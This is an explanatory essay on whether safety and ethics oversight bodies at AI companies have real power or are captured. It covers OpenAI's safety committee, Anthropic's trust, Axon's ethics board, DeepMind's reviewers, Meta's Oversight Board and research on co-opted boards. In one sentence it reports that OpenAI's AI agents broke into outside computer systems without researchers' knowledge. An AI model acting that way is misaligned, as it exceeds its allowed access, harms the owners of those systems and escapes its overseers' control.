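# Whether oversight bodies at AI companies do safety work or are captured by opportunists and ideologues

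## Oversight bodies at AI companies and the ways they can fail

An oversight body at an AI company is a group whose job is to check how the company behaves on safety or ethics. It may be the board of directors, a board committee, a trust, or a panel of expert advisers. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta all have such bodies.

Critics make two complaints about the members of oversight bodies at AI companies. Some say the members are grifters, or opportunists, who want the fee, the status, the access or a later job and do little oversight in return. Others say they are ideologues, who use their seats for a cause outside the body's mandate or hold to their cause whatever the evidence. Both complaints concern motives, which an outsider can rarely see. The bodies' powers are easier to check because companies, legislatures and courts write them down, so it makes sense to start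 with those.

### How a company is run

Shareholders own a company and elect its board of directors. The board hires and can dismiss the chief executive, and it approves the largest decisions. Managers do the rest, which at an AI company includes training and releasing models. Many directors work part-time and serve on several boards, so they hand detailed work such as auditing or risk to small committees.

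The most influential shareholders in a young technology company are usually venture capital firms. In *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*, Fan and Nguyen (2025) describe the standard bargain, in which the firm takes a risk on the startup in exchange for board seats and preferred shares with extra privileges. A director who wants to delay a product for more testing is then arguing with the investors whose money the delay puts at risk.

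Directors also have a fiduciary duty, a legal duty to act with care and loyalty for the company and those it is run for. In an ordinary corporation, those people are, for most purposes, the stockholders. Delaware law, which governs much of American business, favors stockholders most strongly when a board sells control of the company. Under the Revlon doctrine, named after a court case, directors must then seek the best price reasonably available.

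The Delaware Code requires the directors of a public benefit corporation (PBC), a type of for-profit company, to balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the public benefit named in the company's founding certificate. Anthropic and OpenAI's commercial arm, OpenAI Group, are both PBCs.

The change is smaller than one might expect from the name. Directors must weigh the stated benefit, but it gets no priority over the other interests (Practical Law, 2020), and they can decide against it. They also owe no duty to people merely because those people would gain from the benefit. Brian Israel, then Anthropic's general counsel, told TIME in 2024 that the PBC form was "a flexibility, not a mandate" and that he knew of no way for the public to sue over neglect of the mission.

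In July 2026 a court examined these duties for the first time, according to Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations* (2026). Stockholders of a PBC had sued over a sale of control. The judge concluded, in the Delaware Court of Chancery's *Drakes Landing Associates L.P. vs Tilden Park Capital Management L.P* (2026), that the Revlon rule does not govern how PBC directors must behave, since a duty to balance interests is hard to reconcile with a duty to maximize price. The judge left open whether courts should still review such sales with extra care, because the stockholders had failed to overcome a statutory safe harbor. The safe harbor requires a director's decision to be informed, disinterested, and not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve", according to the law firm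 Morrison Foerster (2026).

Directors have the same good legal protection whether they delay a model at great cost to investors or release it next week, as long as they informed themselves and had nothing personal to gain. The law therefore settles little about safety, which depends largely on who sits on the board. Anthropic reached a similar view of its own position. In *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the company explains that it created a further body because public benefit corporation status permits directors to weigh the public interest but does not make them directly accountable to anyone besides stockholders.

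### The bodies and their powers

A board of directors is the strongest kind of oversight body, since the chief executive works for it. It has binding authority, meaning that management must follow its decisions. A board committee has as much of that authority as the board delegates to it. Сизов (2026) reported in *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* that OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) has the final say on whether the company releases a new model. The SSC belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit above the commercial company, according to the same report. Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee, whose two members in October 2026 were Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former Trump White House official, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*.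 Fan and Nguyen want company law to require a safety committee on the board of every AI startup.

A company can have a mission guardian above its board, a person or body that investors do not choose and that has the power to put the mission above profit. The OpenAI Foundation is meant to be one. Anthropic's is the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), designed to have five trustees with no financial stake in the company. The LTBT elects and removes directors who make up a majority of the board, but, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains, it cannot itself dismiss the chief executive.

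Advisory boards can only give advice, which the company is free to ignore. An advisory ethics board usually considers the company's conduct as a whole, while an expert council is a group of specialists who advise on one problem. Google DeepMind's AGI Safety Council, for instance, deals with extreme risks from artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could match people across most mental work. Members of either kind of body can be outsiders or company staff.

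Six large developers compare as follows. The entries for Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta describe 2024, the others late 2026.

| Company | Oversight body | Who appoints the members | Do its decisions bind the company? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safety and Security Committee, a committee of the nonprofit parent's board | The OpenAI Foundation's board | Yes, on model releases |
| Anthropic | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Anthropic's executives chose the first trustees | Yes, but only on who sits in a majority of board seats |
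| Anthropic | Safety and risk committee of the board | The board | Unclear from press accounts of the prospectus |
| Google DeepMind | Responsibility and Safety Council; AGI Safety Council | The company | No; the first of these recommends whether a project should go ahead |
| Microsoft | Aether Committee, an internal ethics committee | The company | No; it advises the leadership |
| Meta | Oversight Board | Trustees whom Meta appointed | Yes, on content on Facebook and Instagram, which is a different matter from model releases |
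| xAI | None known | | |

The blank for xAI is a little odd, because Fan and Nguyen count it among the startups whose founders cited safety when they chose an unusual corporate structure. But a founder can evidently care about safety, or claim to, without giving anyone else a say in it. Elon Musk's SpaceX has since absorbed xAI, and SpaceX's stock market listing concentrated power with Musk, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*.

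Sources disagree on how many of Anthropic's seven directors the trust can elect alone. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that the trust elects four. Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, a news rewrite, reports that it elects three, and that its choice for the seventh seat also needs the consent of a committee the founders are likely to control. If the rewrite is right, the trust cannot elect a majority without that committee's consent.

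### Four ways to fail

An oversight body is captured when it serves management, its own members or an outside cause instead of its mandate. Three of the four failures below are forms of capture. In the other, the body has no power, so there is hardly anything to capture.

Powerlessness is the easiest failure to spot. The founding documents describe the body's role as advising and recommending, and nobody can name a decision it changed. Sometimes the company announces a product without first letting the body discuss it. Axon, the maker of the Taser, did this in 2022 with a plan for Taser-armed drones in schools, and nine members of its ethics board resigned.

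A body that management controls can still look sound on paper, with a veto that nobody ever uses. An outsider has to check who chose the members, who replaces them after a quarrel, and whether everything they know comes from the managers whose work they are judging. Anthropic offers a small example. Daniela Amodei, its president and the chief executive's sister, sits on the board committee that handles nominations. Nasdaq normally requires independent directors there, meaning people with no job at the company and no significant financial tie to it beyond their fee. The Standard reports that Anthropic is exempt because the trust's power over the board makes it a "controlled company". So the power of an independent trust is the legal reason an executive may help pick directors. That doesn't prove that management controls anything, but it shows why a reader should check who makes the appointments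 at every level.

Opportunists show different signs, such as fees or shares that are large for the work, side consulting contracts, poor attendance, or a later job at the company or one of its partners. The most telling sign is that a member let a plainly bad decision through despite having the power and the information to object. If the member lacked either one, their silence is not evidence of their motive.

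An ideologue takes a position before seeing the evidence and keeps it whatever the evidence shows. Another sign is that a member uses the publicity of the seat for matters outside the mandate. Strong opinions alone do not make someone an ideologue. Paul Christiano, a researcher on alignment (the problem of making AI systems pursue the aims that people intend), joined the OpenAI Foundation's board and the SSC in September 2026. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he wrote that he saw a meaningful risk of catastrophic loss of control "in the very near term" and that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce it to an acceptable level. Сизов's headline calls him a well-known fighter against AI. But considering catastrophic risk is a safety committee's job, and he would be an ideologue only if no test result or safeguard could change his vote. He asked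 the world to judge developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results", which is at least a standard that evidence can meet.

From outside, the first two failures are easy to mistake for opportunism. Raj's *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks* recounts that earlier in 2026 OpenAI's AI agents broke into outside computer systems without its researchers' knowledge. Zico Kolter, the Carnegie Mellon professor who chairs the SSC, had not commented publicly on the incidents when Сизов wrote on 11 September. His silence doesn't show which explanation is right, because an opportunist would have kept quiet, and so would a conscientious chair who owed the company confidentiality, had been told too little by managers, or was pressing them hard in private.

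An oversight body without power probably also attracts more opportunists over time. Members who wanted to change decisions leave when they find they can't, while the fee and status remain for whoever replaces them. A critic who later calls the members opportunists may be right about them but wrong to think that replacing them would help, because new members would also have to choose between leaving and staying without power.

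### Ethics washing and the politics of the accusation

Ethics washing is setting up an ethics or safety body to improve a company's reputation without letting it change decisions. The term is modeled on "greenwashing", the same practice with environmental promises. The charge is against the company, and it can be true even if every member of the body is honest. Honest and eminent members do more for the company's reputation, so their presence doesn't disprove the charge. Critics have made a similar charge against Meta's Oversight Board, even though its rulings are binding. They say it avoids controversial decisions and measures its success by poor proxies.

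Intent is hard to prove here as well. A company may found an oversight body in good faith and stop listening to it when a rival gets ahead. Outsiders can look for a decision that cost the company money or slowed it down and that the company would not have made without the body, since even one is stronger evidence than published principles.

Accusations of this sort come from people with very different interests. Safety advocates tend to criticize bodies they find too weak or too comfortable. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator thezvi complained that the LTBT looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body", and that the founders and employees together can overrule it. Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, two former OpenAI directors, argued in a 2024 article quoted by TIME that self-regulation without outside oversight becomes unenforceable under the pressure of profit.

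Investors and employees have criticized directors for the opposite fault, putting safety or candor ahead of the business. In November 2023 OpenAI's board, which included Toner and McCauley, dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. By Fan and Nguyen's account, nearly 670 of 700 employees then signed a letter threatening to leave and accusing the directors of lacking "competence, judgment and care for our mission and employees". Altman returned within days. One commentator quoted by Fan and Nguyen described the fight as one between two tribes, with the safety-minded side holding to a "credo". Many of the signatories held valuable equity in the company, and the dismissal threatened its value. Their financial interest is a reason to check the accusation, but it doesn't make the accusation false, and the directors had given the public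 very little explanation for the dismissal.

Oversight bodies can also fail because of party politics. In 2019 Google closed an outside advisory council a week after announcing it, following protests over some members, including Kay Coles James, the president of a right-wing think tank. Conservative critics, in turn, suspect ethics staff of writing their own politics into products. People in these disputes often use "ideologue" to mean someone whose politics they oppose, and those who lose out from a powerful oversight body's decisions will use the word for its members.

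A judgment about a particular body therefore needs more than the accusation and the member's biography. It needs answers to six questions, with motive late in the order because the earlier answers determine what a member's behavior can reveal:

1. What may the body decide, and what becomes of its advice?
2. Who picks the members, what do they know, and what do they gain?
3. What does the company tell them?
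4. Who can overrule or remove them?
5. Whose cause do they serve?
6. Are outside auditors and evaluators any harder to capture?

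## What the body may decide and what becomes of its advice

A company sets out an oversight body's powers in a mandate, which may be a charter, bylaws or sometimes only a blog post. An outsider can learn a good deal from the mandate before knowing anything about the members. The outsider can check which decisions reach the body and who selects them, whether it hears of a product while the design can still change, whether management must follow its advice, whether members may publish that advice, and whether the body has its own money and staff.

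Axon, the Taser maker, founded an AI ethics board in 2018 to advise it on new policing technology, "not to formally approve particular products", according to the board's *First Report of the Axon AI & Policing Technology Ethics Board* (2019). Its advice was therefore not binding. In a list of operating principles, Axon promised the board an opportunity to discuss any new AI application or police technology that might carry substantial ethical risks. It also promised to discuss products that raised ethical concerns before launching them.

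Axon's promise did not guarantee early consultation. Axon would judge which risks were substantial, the promise set no minimum time for the discussion, and Axon faced no penalty for breaking it. The mandate was better on the other questions. Members could publish reports, and the Policing Project, a center at New York University School of Law, supplied the staff, with $20,000 from Axon toward its expenses.

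### Five design choices

In *How to design an AI ethics board*, Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023) describe five choices in setting up such a board: its responsibilities, legal structure, members, decision-making process and resources. They find no combination that suits every company.

A board's responsibilities can range from advising executives on strategy to reviewing each release. Strategic advice can influence early decisions, such as the choice of research topics or investors, but it only works if executives already take risk seriously. A release review comes later and has a clearer effect, because the company can still hold the product back. Schuett and colleagues consider the release decision one of the most important points to intervene. A board can also interpret the company's ethics principles, which are usually too vague to apply without help, or check its risk assessments. Checking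 adds a safeguard, but staff may be less thorough if they expect the board to catch what they miss, which is dangerous when a part-time board can only look for obvious errors. A board can also take reports from whistleblowers, who may trust it more than they trust their managers. Schuett and colleagues find this role very promising but easy to get wrong.

An oversight board can be internal or external. An internal board consists of employees, who know the organization and hear news informally. But senior managers can dissolve it at any time, and its members risk their careers if they object to a profitable product. An external board is either a separate legal entity or a group of outsiders under contract. It can hold the company to an agreement and its members have less to fear, but they take longer to find out what is happening inside the company. The authors expect few companies to accept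 a strong external board because it would limit what they can do.

They favor having a special committee pick the first members and the board choose their successors, because a company that fills every vacancy can steer the board over time. They would allow members to be removed only for special reasons, such as a breach of the board's code of conduct, and never for a decision the company disliked. Most existing boards have 10 to 20 members. A large board can handle more cases and is harmed less by one member's conflict of interest, but a small board reaches agreement more easily. Full-time members would understand the company better than part-time members, but few qualified people are free to take such a job.

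Rules for voting and calling meetings can decide outcomes. A board that needs a very large majority to act will tend not to act, and if only the company can call a meeting, the board may miss an emergency. If a contract makes the board's decisions binding, a company that breaks it would typically owe compensation, but the board could not force it to carry out the decision. Rights that come from a special class of stock or from the company's charter are easier to enforce. Meta's Oversight Board relies on a contract, while Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust holds special stock.

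A board's resources include money, information and outside experts. A company that pays a board directly can use the payments as leverage, so Meta funds its board through a trust several years in advance. Outside experts help a board that lacks time or technical skill, but they add little if the company would have hired the same auditor anyway.

These choices depend on one another. A board with a veto over releases, two meetings a year and no staff will mostly approve what managers put in front of it. A well-staffed board without a veto can at least publish a good argument, if its members are free to do so.

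### Axon's ethics board

In 2019 Axon's board had eleven members, with backgrounds in AI, privacy, law enforcement and civil liberties. About forty civil rights groups, including the ACLU and the NAACP, had written to the new board in April 2018 that real-time face recognition on police body cameras was categorically unethical. Most of the civil liberties and racial justice advocates Axon invited to join declined, some because members had to sign non-disclosure agreements. The agreements barred members from discussing a product until it was public, so they could never discuss one that Axon dropped during development.

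The board nevertheless got results without needing a veto. In its 2019 report, it concluded that face recognition was not reliable enough to justify its use on body cameras and asked Axon to commit to not developing face-matching products. Axon put face recognition on hold. It later agreed to adopt nearly all of the board's ethical recommendations on Fleet 3, a camera system for police cars, according to the Policing Project's *Axon AI Ethics Board releases update on recent work*. Axon also withdrew a tool for collecting data from social media, as members recalled in the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022).

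In 2021 Axon told the board that it planned a Taser that could be attached to drones and robots. *Axon's Project ION* (Friedman, Abd-Almageed and colleagues, 2023) describes what followed. Barry Friedman, a law professor at New York University, had chaired the board. His co-authors were Policing Project staff and the other board members who later resigned.

The board considered the plan for more than a year. It narrowed the question to a pilot program in which police would fire a Taser from a drone only when approaching an armed person would endanger an officer. Tasers reach only about 25 feet, so officers who face an armed person often use guns instead. Police in the United States had shot and killed more than a thousand people in the previous year, and a Taser on a drone might have saved some of them.

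Members then designed the safest pilot they could think of. A human would make every decision to fire, and the weapon would stay locked until a supervisor confirmed that firing was lawful and within policy. Police forces would need a legislature's permission and have to publish footage of each incident. The board also wanted to know whether Tasers make police use force more often, and Axon agreed to pay for a review of the research. Only three of the studies could establish cause and effect, and their results conflicted. In one, Chicago officers with Tasers used force 10 percent more often overall and did not use their guns any less.

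In May 2022 the board voted eight to four against the pilot, even with every safeguard in place. The four in favor thought the safeguards were good enough, given the lives at stake. The eight doubted that the safeguards would work in practice in American policing. The country has some 18,000 police agencies of very uneven quality, many enforce their own rules poorly, and officers fired by one agency often find work at another. Some members also feared that competitors would copy the product without the safeguards. One can disagree with the eight, but they did not behave like people who had made up their minds in advance. They spent a year examining the best case for the weapon and asked for evidence that might have counted against their position.

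Axon announced Taser drones anyway, for a different purpose, less than three weeks after the vote and before the board had explained its reasons to the company. On 24 May a gunman had killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. On 2 June Rick Smith, Axon's chief executive, presented a plan to station drones in schools. A remote operator could use a school's cameras to help send them against a gunman. The board had discussed this use briefly but never evaluated it. Axon told board members about the plan shortly before announcing it, and they objected strongly. Friedman told The Markup that he "begged" Smith to consult the board first (*Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones*, 2023).

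Nine of the twelve members resigned on 6 June. Schuett and colleagues write nine of eleven, apparently because they took the board's size from its 2019 report. Only eight members had voted against the police pilot, so at least one who had supported it resigned as well. That fits the members' own explanation, that the broken promise to consult them was a major reason, better than it fits a walkout by opponents of the weapon.

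*Axon halts Taser drone work* (Dastin and Dave, 2022) reported that the company announced a pause on Sunday, 5 June, the day before the joint resignation statement, while a board member was telling the reporters of an exodus. The former members attribute the pause to the resignations, while Smith attributed it to "feedback". The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group with a lawyer on the board, thanked both the board and the people who had protested on social media (EFF, 2022). The board probably doesn't deserve sole credit, since much of the public disliked the idea as soon as they heard of it. Smith told Police Magazine that the school drone was "an idea, not a product" and a long way off.

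The board disbanded soon afterwards. In September 2022 Axon unveiled an Ethics and Equity Advisory Council, led by an Axon executive vice president, which advises on "a limited number of products per year". A year later The Markup found no public reports from the council and no copy of its operating principles on Axon's website, and the old board's reports seemed to have disappeared from the site. Axon had meanwhile bought Sky-Hero, a Belgian maker of drones for police and military use, and said it was still exploring the Taser drone in research and development but was not yet selling one. A foundation that held Axon shares asked fellow shareholders to vote to end the project. It also complained in its proposal that Smith had not committed to heeding the new council either.

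In December 2025, the Edmonton Police Service in Canada announced a limited trial of Axon body cameras with face recognition (*Police begin Proof of Concept testing of Facial Recognition*, 2025). Smith (2025), in *Exploring the future of responsible facial recognition on body-worn cameras*, wrote that Axon had paused in 2019 because the technology was not ready, and that it was now resuming its evaluation. Friedman told the Associated Press that he was concerned about the lack of public debate, testing and expert vetting.

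Resuming does not in itself breach the 2019 advice, because the board had left open whether better technology could one day justify face recognition on body cameras. But it also wanted proof that the technology worked equally well across races and genders, evidence of real benefits, and a democratic decision in each place that adopted it. The people who set those conditions are no longer in a position to check whether they are met.

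### DeepMind Health's Independent Reviewers

The Axon board's confidentiality agreements limited what it could tell the public. DeepMind, a British AI company that Google bought in 2014, tried a less restrictive arrangement for its medical division, DeepMind Health. The division supplied hospitals in Britain's National Health Service with Streams, an app that alerts clinicians to patients at risk. In 2017 the British privacy regulator found that one of these hospitals had illegally transferred patient records to the company.

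DeepMind announced a panel of Independent Reviewers when it launched DeepMind Health in February 2016. The panel had nine members, according to the DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2017), and its chair was Julian Huppert, a former member of Parliament. In *Independent Reviewers* (2017), DeepMind described the members as free to ask any questions, explore any areas and reach their own conclusions, but it did not offer them a veto. On paper, the mandate was still about as good as an advisory panel gets. Hetan Shah, the executive director of the Royal Statistical Society, told the Science Media Centre that the panel had its own budget, unfettered access and no non-disclosure agreements, and he urged other companies to copy it.

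The panel met four times a year to examine data-sharing agreements, security and products, and it published reports in July 2017 and June 2018. In the 2018 report, the members checked what DeepMind had done about the previous year's concerns. Every advisory board could do this with little effort, and it is much harder to ignore than a new list of advice each year. The members also drew up twelve principles of ethical conduct for companies in the health sector.

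The reviewers also took up the more awkward subject of how DeepMind Health would make money and how it related to Alphabet, Google's parent company. Lovett's *Independent review of DeepMind raises questions over company's business model, monopoly threat* reports that they worried the company could come to monopolize its field. Their main request was that DeepMind clarify its profit model, according to BloombergQuint's *Alphabet's DeepMind Should Clarify Profit Model, Panel Says* (2018). The panel would have avoided this subject if it had existed only to flatter the company.

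King (2018), in *DeepMind Health Response to Independent Reviewers' Report 2018*, replied for the company on the day the report was published that the reviewers' "robust challenges make us better". The reviewers had asked about DeepMind Health's relationship with Alphabet. Five months later, it was announced that Streams, the division's main product, and the team behind it would move to Google Health UK, another Alphabet company, according to the website of Royal Free London, the first hospital group to work with DeepMind. The 2018 report appears to have been the panel's last.

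The move may have had good business reasons unrelated to getting rid of the reviewers, but the effect on oversight is the same either way. The panel's remit was DeepMind Health, so it had no right to keep reviewing the app and the patients' data after they moved. A mandate can prevent this by attaching the body to the product or the data rather than to a division, or by requiring any successor to keep the body in place. Such a clause is worth looking for because AI companies reorganize often.

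### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta gave its Oversight Board the power to overrule the company, which neither Axon's board nor DeepMind's reviewers had. Users who disagree with Meta's decision to remove a post or leave it up can appeal to the board. The board picks some of these cases, and its ruling on the post binds Meta. It can also recommend changes to the rules that apply to everyone, but Meta can refuse them. Dawn's *Facebook board admits frustrations in oversight work* describes this division of powers as it stood after five years.

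The board's binding rulings cover a tiny share of Meta's decisions about posts. Meta's platforms have billions of users, according to Dawn's report. Even if the board ruled on a post every day of the year, and Meta made only one decision about a post per thousand users each year, two billion users would mean two million decisions and 365 rulings, or about one ruling for every 5,500 decisions. Meta surely makes far more decisions than that, so the true share must be much smaller, and nearly everyone who disagrees with Meta about a post will never get a ruling.

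The board's influence on ordinary users therefore depends on its advice. According to the Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report Highlights Board's Impact in the Year of Elections*, it had made 317 recommendations since 2021, and it classed 74 percent of them, about 235, as successful. These include recommendations that Meta has carried out, those still in progress, and those that Meta reports as work it already does. The last kind may have changed nothing. The 74 percent is not a count of proven changes, although the board does require Meta to prove that it has implemented a recommendation, which is better than taking the company's word.

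Meta's *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner, 2026) gives more recent figures. By December 2025, the company had responded to 326 recommendations. An appendix on the second half of that year sorts recommendations by subject and status, with the following totals.

| Subject | Complete | In progress | Long term | No further updates | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 8 | 2 | 5 | 1 | 16 |
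| Policy | 6 | 34 | 3 | 0 | 43 |
| Enforcement | 7 | 13 | 9 | 1 | 30 |
| All | 21 | 49 | 17 | 2 | 89 |

Just under a quarter of the 89 recommendations in the appendix were complete. The board has made 326, and the appendix presumably omits those that Meta had closed earlier, so this is not the success rate over the board's whole life. Half of the transparency recommendations were complete, but only 6 of the 43 on policy were, although the policy recommendations are the ones that change what users may post. A recommendation marked "in progress" may be completed next month or never, so comparing this table with the same table a year later would be more informative than reading any single edition.

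Some of the advice has mattered. Meta began labeling AI-created and altered content in 2024 after the board called for it, and a rule like that affects far more posts than the board could rule on. The importance of a body's binding decisions therefore depends on what they cover. Meta agreed to be bound by the board's decisions on individual posts, where losing affects it very little, but kept the final decision on its rules. A committee that can block the release of a model, as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can on paper, can make decisions that cost the company significant money.

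### OpenAI's well-being council

OpenAI also has a purely advisory council. In October 2025, OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025) introduced the members, specialists in mental health, youth development and related fields who would advise the company, pose questions and help define healthy interactions with AI. OpenAI had already consulted many of them informally, for instance on parental controls. The council would advise on products, research and policy, but OpenAI wrote in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* that it "remains accountable for the choices we make".

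The council's best-known advice concerned a planned "adult mode", which would let ChatGPT produce erotic text. When OpenAI briefed the members in January 2026, all eight opposed it, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode* and Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*, which both rely on a single Wall Street Journal report. The members warned that users could become emotionally dependent on the chatbot and that minors would get around the age checks. At one point OpenAI's age detection misclassified minors as adults about 12 percent of the time.

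OpenAI continued the work after the briefing. It later postponed the launch indefinitely but insisted that the feature was still coming. It is unclear whether the council deserves any credit for the delay, because the age checks failed so often that this was reason enough to wait. The episode does show that members OpenAI had picked itself were willing to give it unanimous, unwelcome advice, which counts against calling them opportunists, although the public learned of that advice from a newspaper.

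### Whether publicity and resignation can replace a veto

Defenders of advisory boards reasonably reply that a company will often listen to its advisers without being forced to, because advisers who are ignored may resign or go public, and a scandal is expensive. Employees and shareholders can add to the pressure once they know about the disagreement.

Axon's early years support this. The company gave up face recognition, withdrew the social media tool and changed Fleet 3 on the advice of a board that could not compel it. Even the failure in 2022 supports it to a degree, because Axon halted the school drone within three days of announcing it, although the eight-to-four vote had not stopped the project.

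But the reply depends on conditions that often don't hold, such as outsiders being able to find out about the disagreement. Axon's members could speak about the drone because Smith had announced it and Axon had agreed beforehand that a full report on the vote would be published. If the company had developed the weapon quietly after the vote, with no such agreement, the members would have had to choose between staying silent and breaking their contracts. An AI company's advisers may be in that position for months before a release, when their advice could do the most good.

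The product also has to be one that the public can readily dislike, such as electric weapons above a classroom. It would be much harder to start a protest over a safety test that a company cut short or a technical safeguard that works less well than it should, and many of the serious disputes about AI models are of this kind. Publicity can also work against the advisers, as it did in 2019, when protests over the members of Google's council brought the council down.

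Resignation is also weak because members can only do it once. A threat to resign may restrain a company for years if nobody has to carry it out. After nine members of Axon's ethics board resigned, the company had a few days of bad press and then set up a new council under one of its own executives. It had paused the drone project but continued to research the drone. The members were probably right to leave, since staying would have lent their names to a process that Axon had just ignored, but they then had no say in what the company did with face recognition three years later.

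So advice can work without being binding, mostly when it comes early and the company has not yet committed to the product. A reader can check the record for decisions that the body changed and for a published case in which the company refused the advice and gave reasons. Axon's old board could name several decisions it had changed. Ryan Calo, a law professor who resigned from the board, still thought its influence was too weak a protection. He told The Markup that "law needs to be a backstop", because commercial interests can easily override ethics that are not legally binding.

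## Who picks the members, what they know and what they gain

A body with the power to stop a product needs members who can recognize a reason to use that power and are willing to do so. Critics who call the members opportunists mean that they are unwilling. Economists have spent decades studying a more ordinary explanation, that chief executives help choose the people who are supposed to watch them.

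### Why successful chief executives get mild boards

Shareholders almost always elect the candidates the company puts forward, and the chief executive has usually approved the list first. *Endogenously Chosen Boards of Directors and Their Monitoring of the CEO* (Hermalin and Weisbach, 1998) explains why some boards still stand up to the chief executive, using a model in which the chief executive and the existing directors bargain over who fills vacancies. *The Role of Boards of Directors in Corporate Governance* (Adams, Hermalin and Weisbach, 2008) sets out the model's steps.

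The board first judges the chief executive's ability by watching how the company performs. It can then hire a replacement, or keep the chief executive and negotiate over salary and new directors. Afterwards the board decides whether to look more closely at the chief executive's ability. Doing so is a burden for directors, especially those with personal or professional ties to the chief executive, so a board with many such directors is less likely to do it. If the board looks and finds bad news, it can still dismiss the chief executive.

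A chief executive who has survived the first round of review can only lose from a closer one, and so wants directors who won't look closely. Whether the chief executive gets them depends on past results, because someone who has done well is hard to replace and can ask for more money, friendlier directors or both. The board would rather grant friendlier directors. The directors think their present degree of independence is about right, and a small move away from the best level does very little harm, while a raise costs the full amount from the first dollar. So the directors give way mostly on independence, and a successful chief executive ends up with a board that scrutinizes less.

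In this model, the board becomes a little less willing to investigate with each appointment, even though nobody is corrupt and each director can believe that the latest appointment was a reasonable favor to a talented manager. Adams and colleagues report several studies that fit the model. They found that boards were less independent where the chief executive had more bargaining power. The evidence on time in office is mixed. One study found that long-serving chief executives had less independent boards, as the model predicts, while another found a slight and statistically insignificant tendency the other way.

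"Doing well" in the model means making profits. If the model holds for AI companies, a chief executive has the most say over appointments when the company's products are selling best, which is also when the most people are exposed to any fault in them.

Adams and colleagues also describe a model by the economist Vincent Warther that helps explain why directors with doubts keep quiet. In the model, each director has some private information about the chief executive, and a director who reveals bad news risks losing the seat if the others disagree. Several directors may then share the same worry without knowing it, and an outsider would see a unanimous board.

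### Measuring how many directors came after the chief executive

The usual check on a board is to count its independent directors. Coles, Daniel and Naveen (2014), in *Co-opted Boards*, proposed counting co-opted directors instead, meaning those who joined after the chief executive took office. Their measure is

$$\text{Co-option} = \frac{\text{number of directors appointed after the chief executive took office}}{\text{total number of directors}}$$

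The co-option measure runs from 0 to 1. A second version weights each director by years on the board, on the theory that longer-serving directors have more influence. A third measure, non-co-opted independence, is the share of the board made up of independent directors who were already there when the chief executive arrived.

Take an invented board of eight. The chief executive was already a director when she got the top job six years ago.

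| Directors | Independent? | Joined before or after she took office | Years on the board |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chief executive | No | Before | 10 |
| Two outside directors | Yes | Before | 12 and 8 |
| The finance chief | No | After | 5 |
| Four outside directors | Yes | After | 4, 3, 2 and 1 |

Six of the eight directors are independent, so the company can truthfully advertise a board that is 75 percent independent. But five of the eight joined after the chief executive, so co-option is 62.5 percent. Non-co-opted independence, the share of directors who are independent and didn't join under this chief executive, is only 25 percent. Weighted by years of service, co-option is lower, at a third, because the five newcomers account for 15 of the board's 45 years. If the director with 12 years of service retires and another outsider takes the seat, the board is still 75 percent independent,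 but unweighted co-option rises to 75 percent and only one independent director remains from before the chief executive's arrival.

Coles and colleagues applied these measures to large, medium and small American companies in the S&P 1500 from 1996 to 2010, using about 18,000 yearly observations of boards. On average, 69 percent of directors were independent, but 47 percent of the board had joined after the chief executive took office. Independent directors who had joined before the chief executive took office made up about a third of the board.

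Boards are normally more likely to dismiss a chief executive when the company's shares do worse than the market. That link weakened by almost two-thirds when co-option rose from its average by one standard deviation, or about three directors on a board of ten, and it nearly disappeared on a fully co-opted board. The same increase in co-option went with about 7 percent more pay for the chief executive, or some $345,000 a year, without a matching increase in how much of that pay depended on results. Companies with more co-opted boards also invested somewhat more in physical assets, although this result vanished when the researchers compared companies within an industry instead of following each company over time.

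The number of independent directors explained little of the difference in monitoring. Independent directors who joined after the chief executive were associated with weak monitoring, much like directors who were not independent, while those who joined before were associated with stronger monitoring. This may be why earlier research struggled to find benefits from independent boards.

A correlation of this kind can mislead, since a chief executive who is powerful for some other reason might get both a friendly board and high pay. Coles and colleagues checked for this using a 2002 rule change, when the two main American stock exchanges began to require listed companies to have a majority of independent directors. Companies that fell short added new directors, who joined after the chief executive had taken office, so the rule made boards more co-opted as well as more independent. The effect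 on pay remained in this test and was larger. The effect on dismissals also remained, but with weaker statistical support, and the effect on investment became too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

The study has some limits that matter for judging an AI company. Few companies announce that they have fired their chief executive, so the researchers counted every departure before the age of 60 as forced, which must include some people who wanted to leave. They also measured whether boards protected shareholders, which a board could do while neglecting safety. Most importantly, the measure is based on when directors joined, and the researchers only assumed that the chief executive had a hand in choosing them. At a company whose founder is still in charge, nearly every director counts as co-opted, whoever picked them. That would include a director elected by Anthropic's trust, and Paul Christiano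 at OpenAI, even though he has publicly criticized the company. A high score is therefore a reason to find out who proposed each member.

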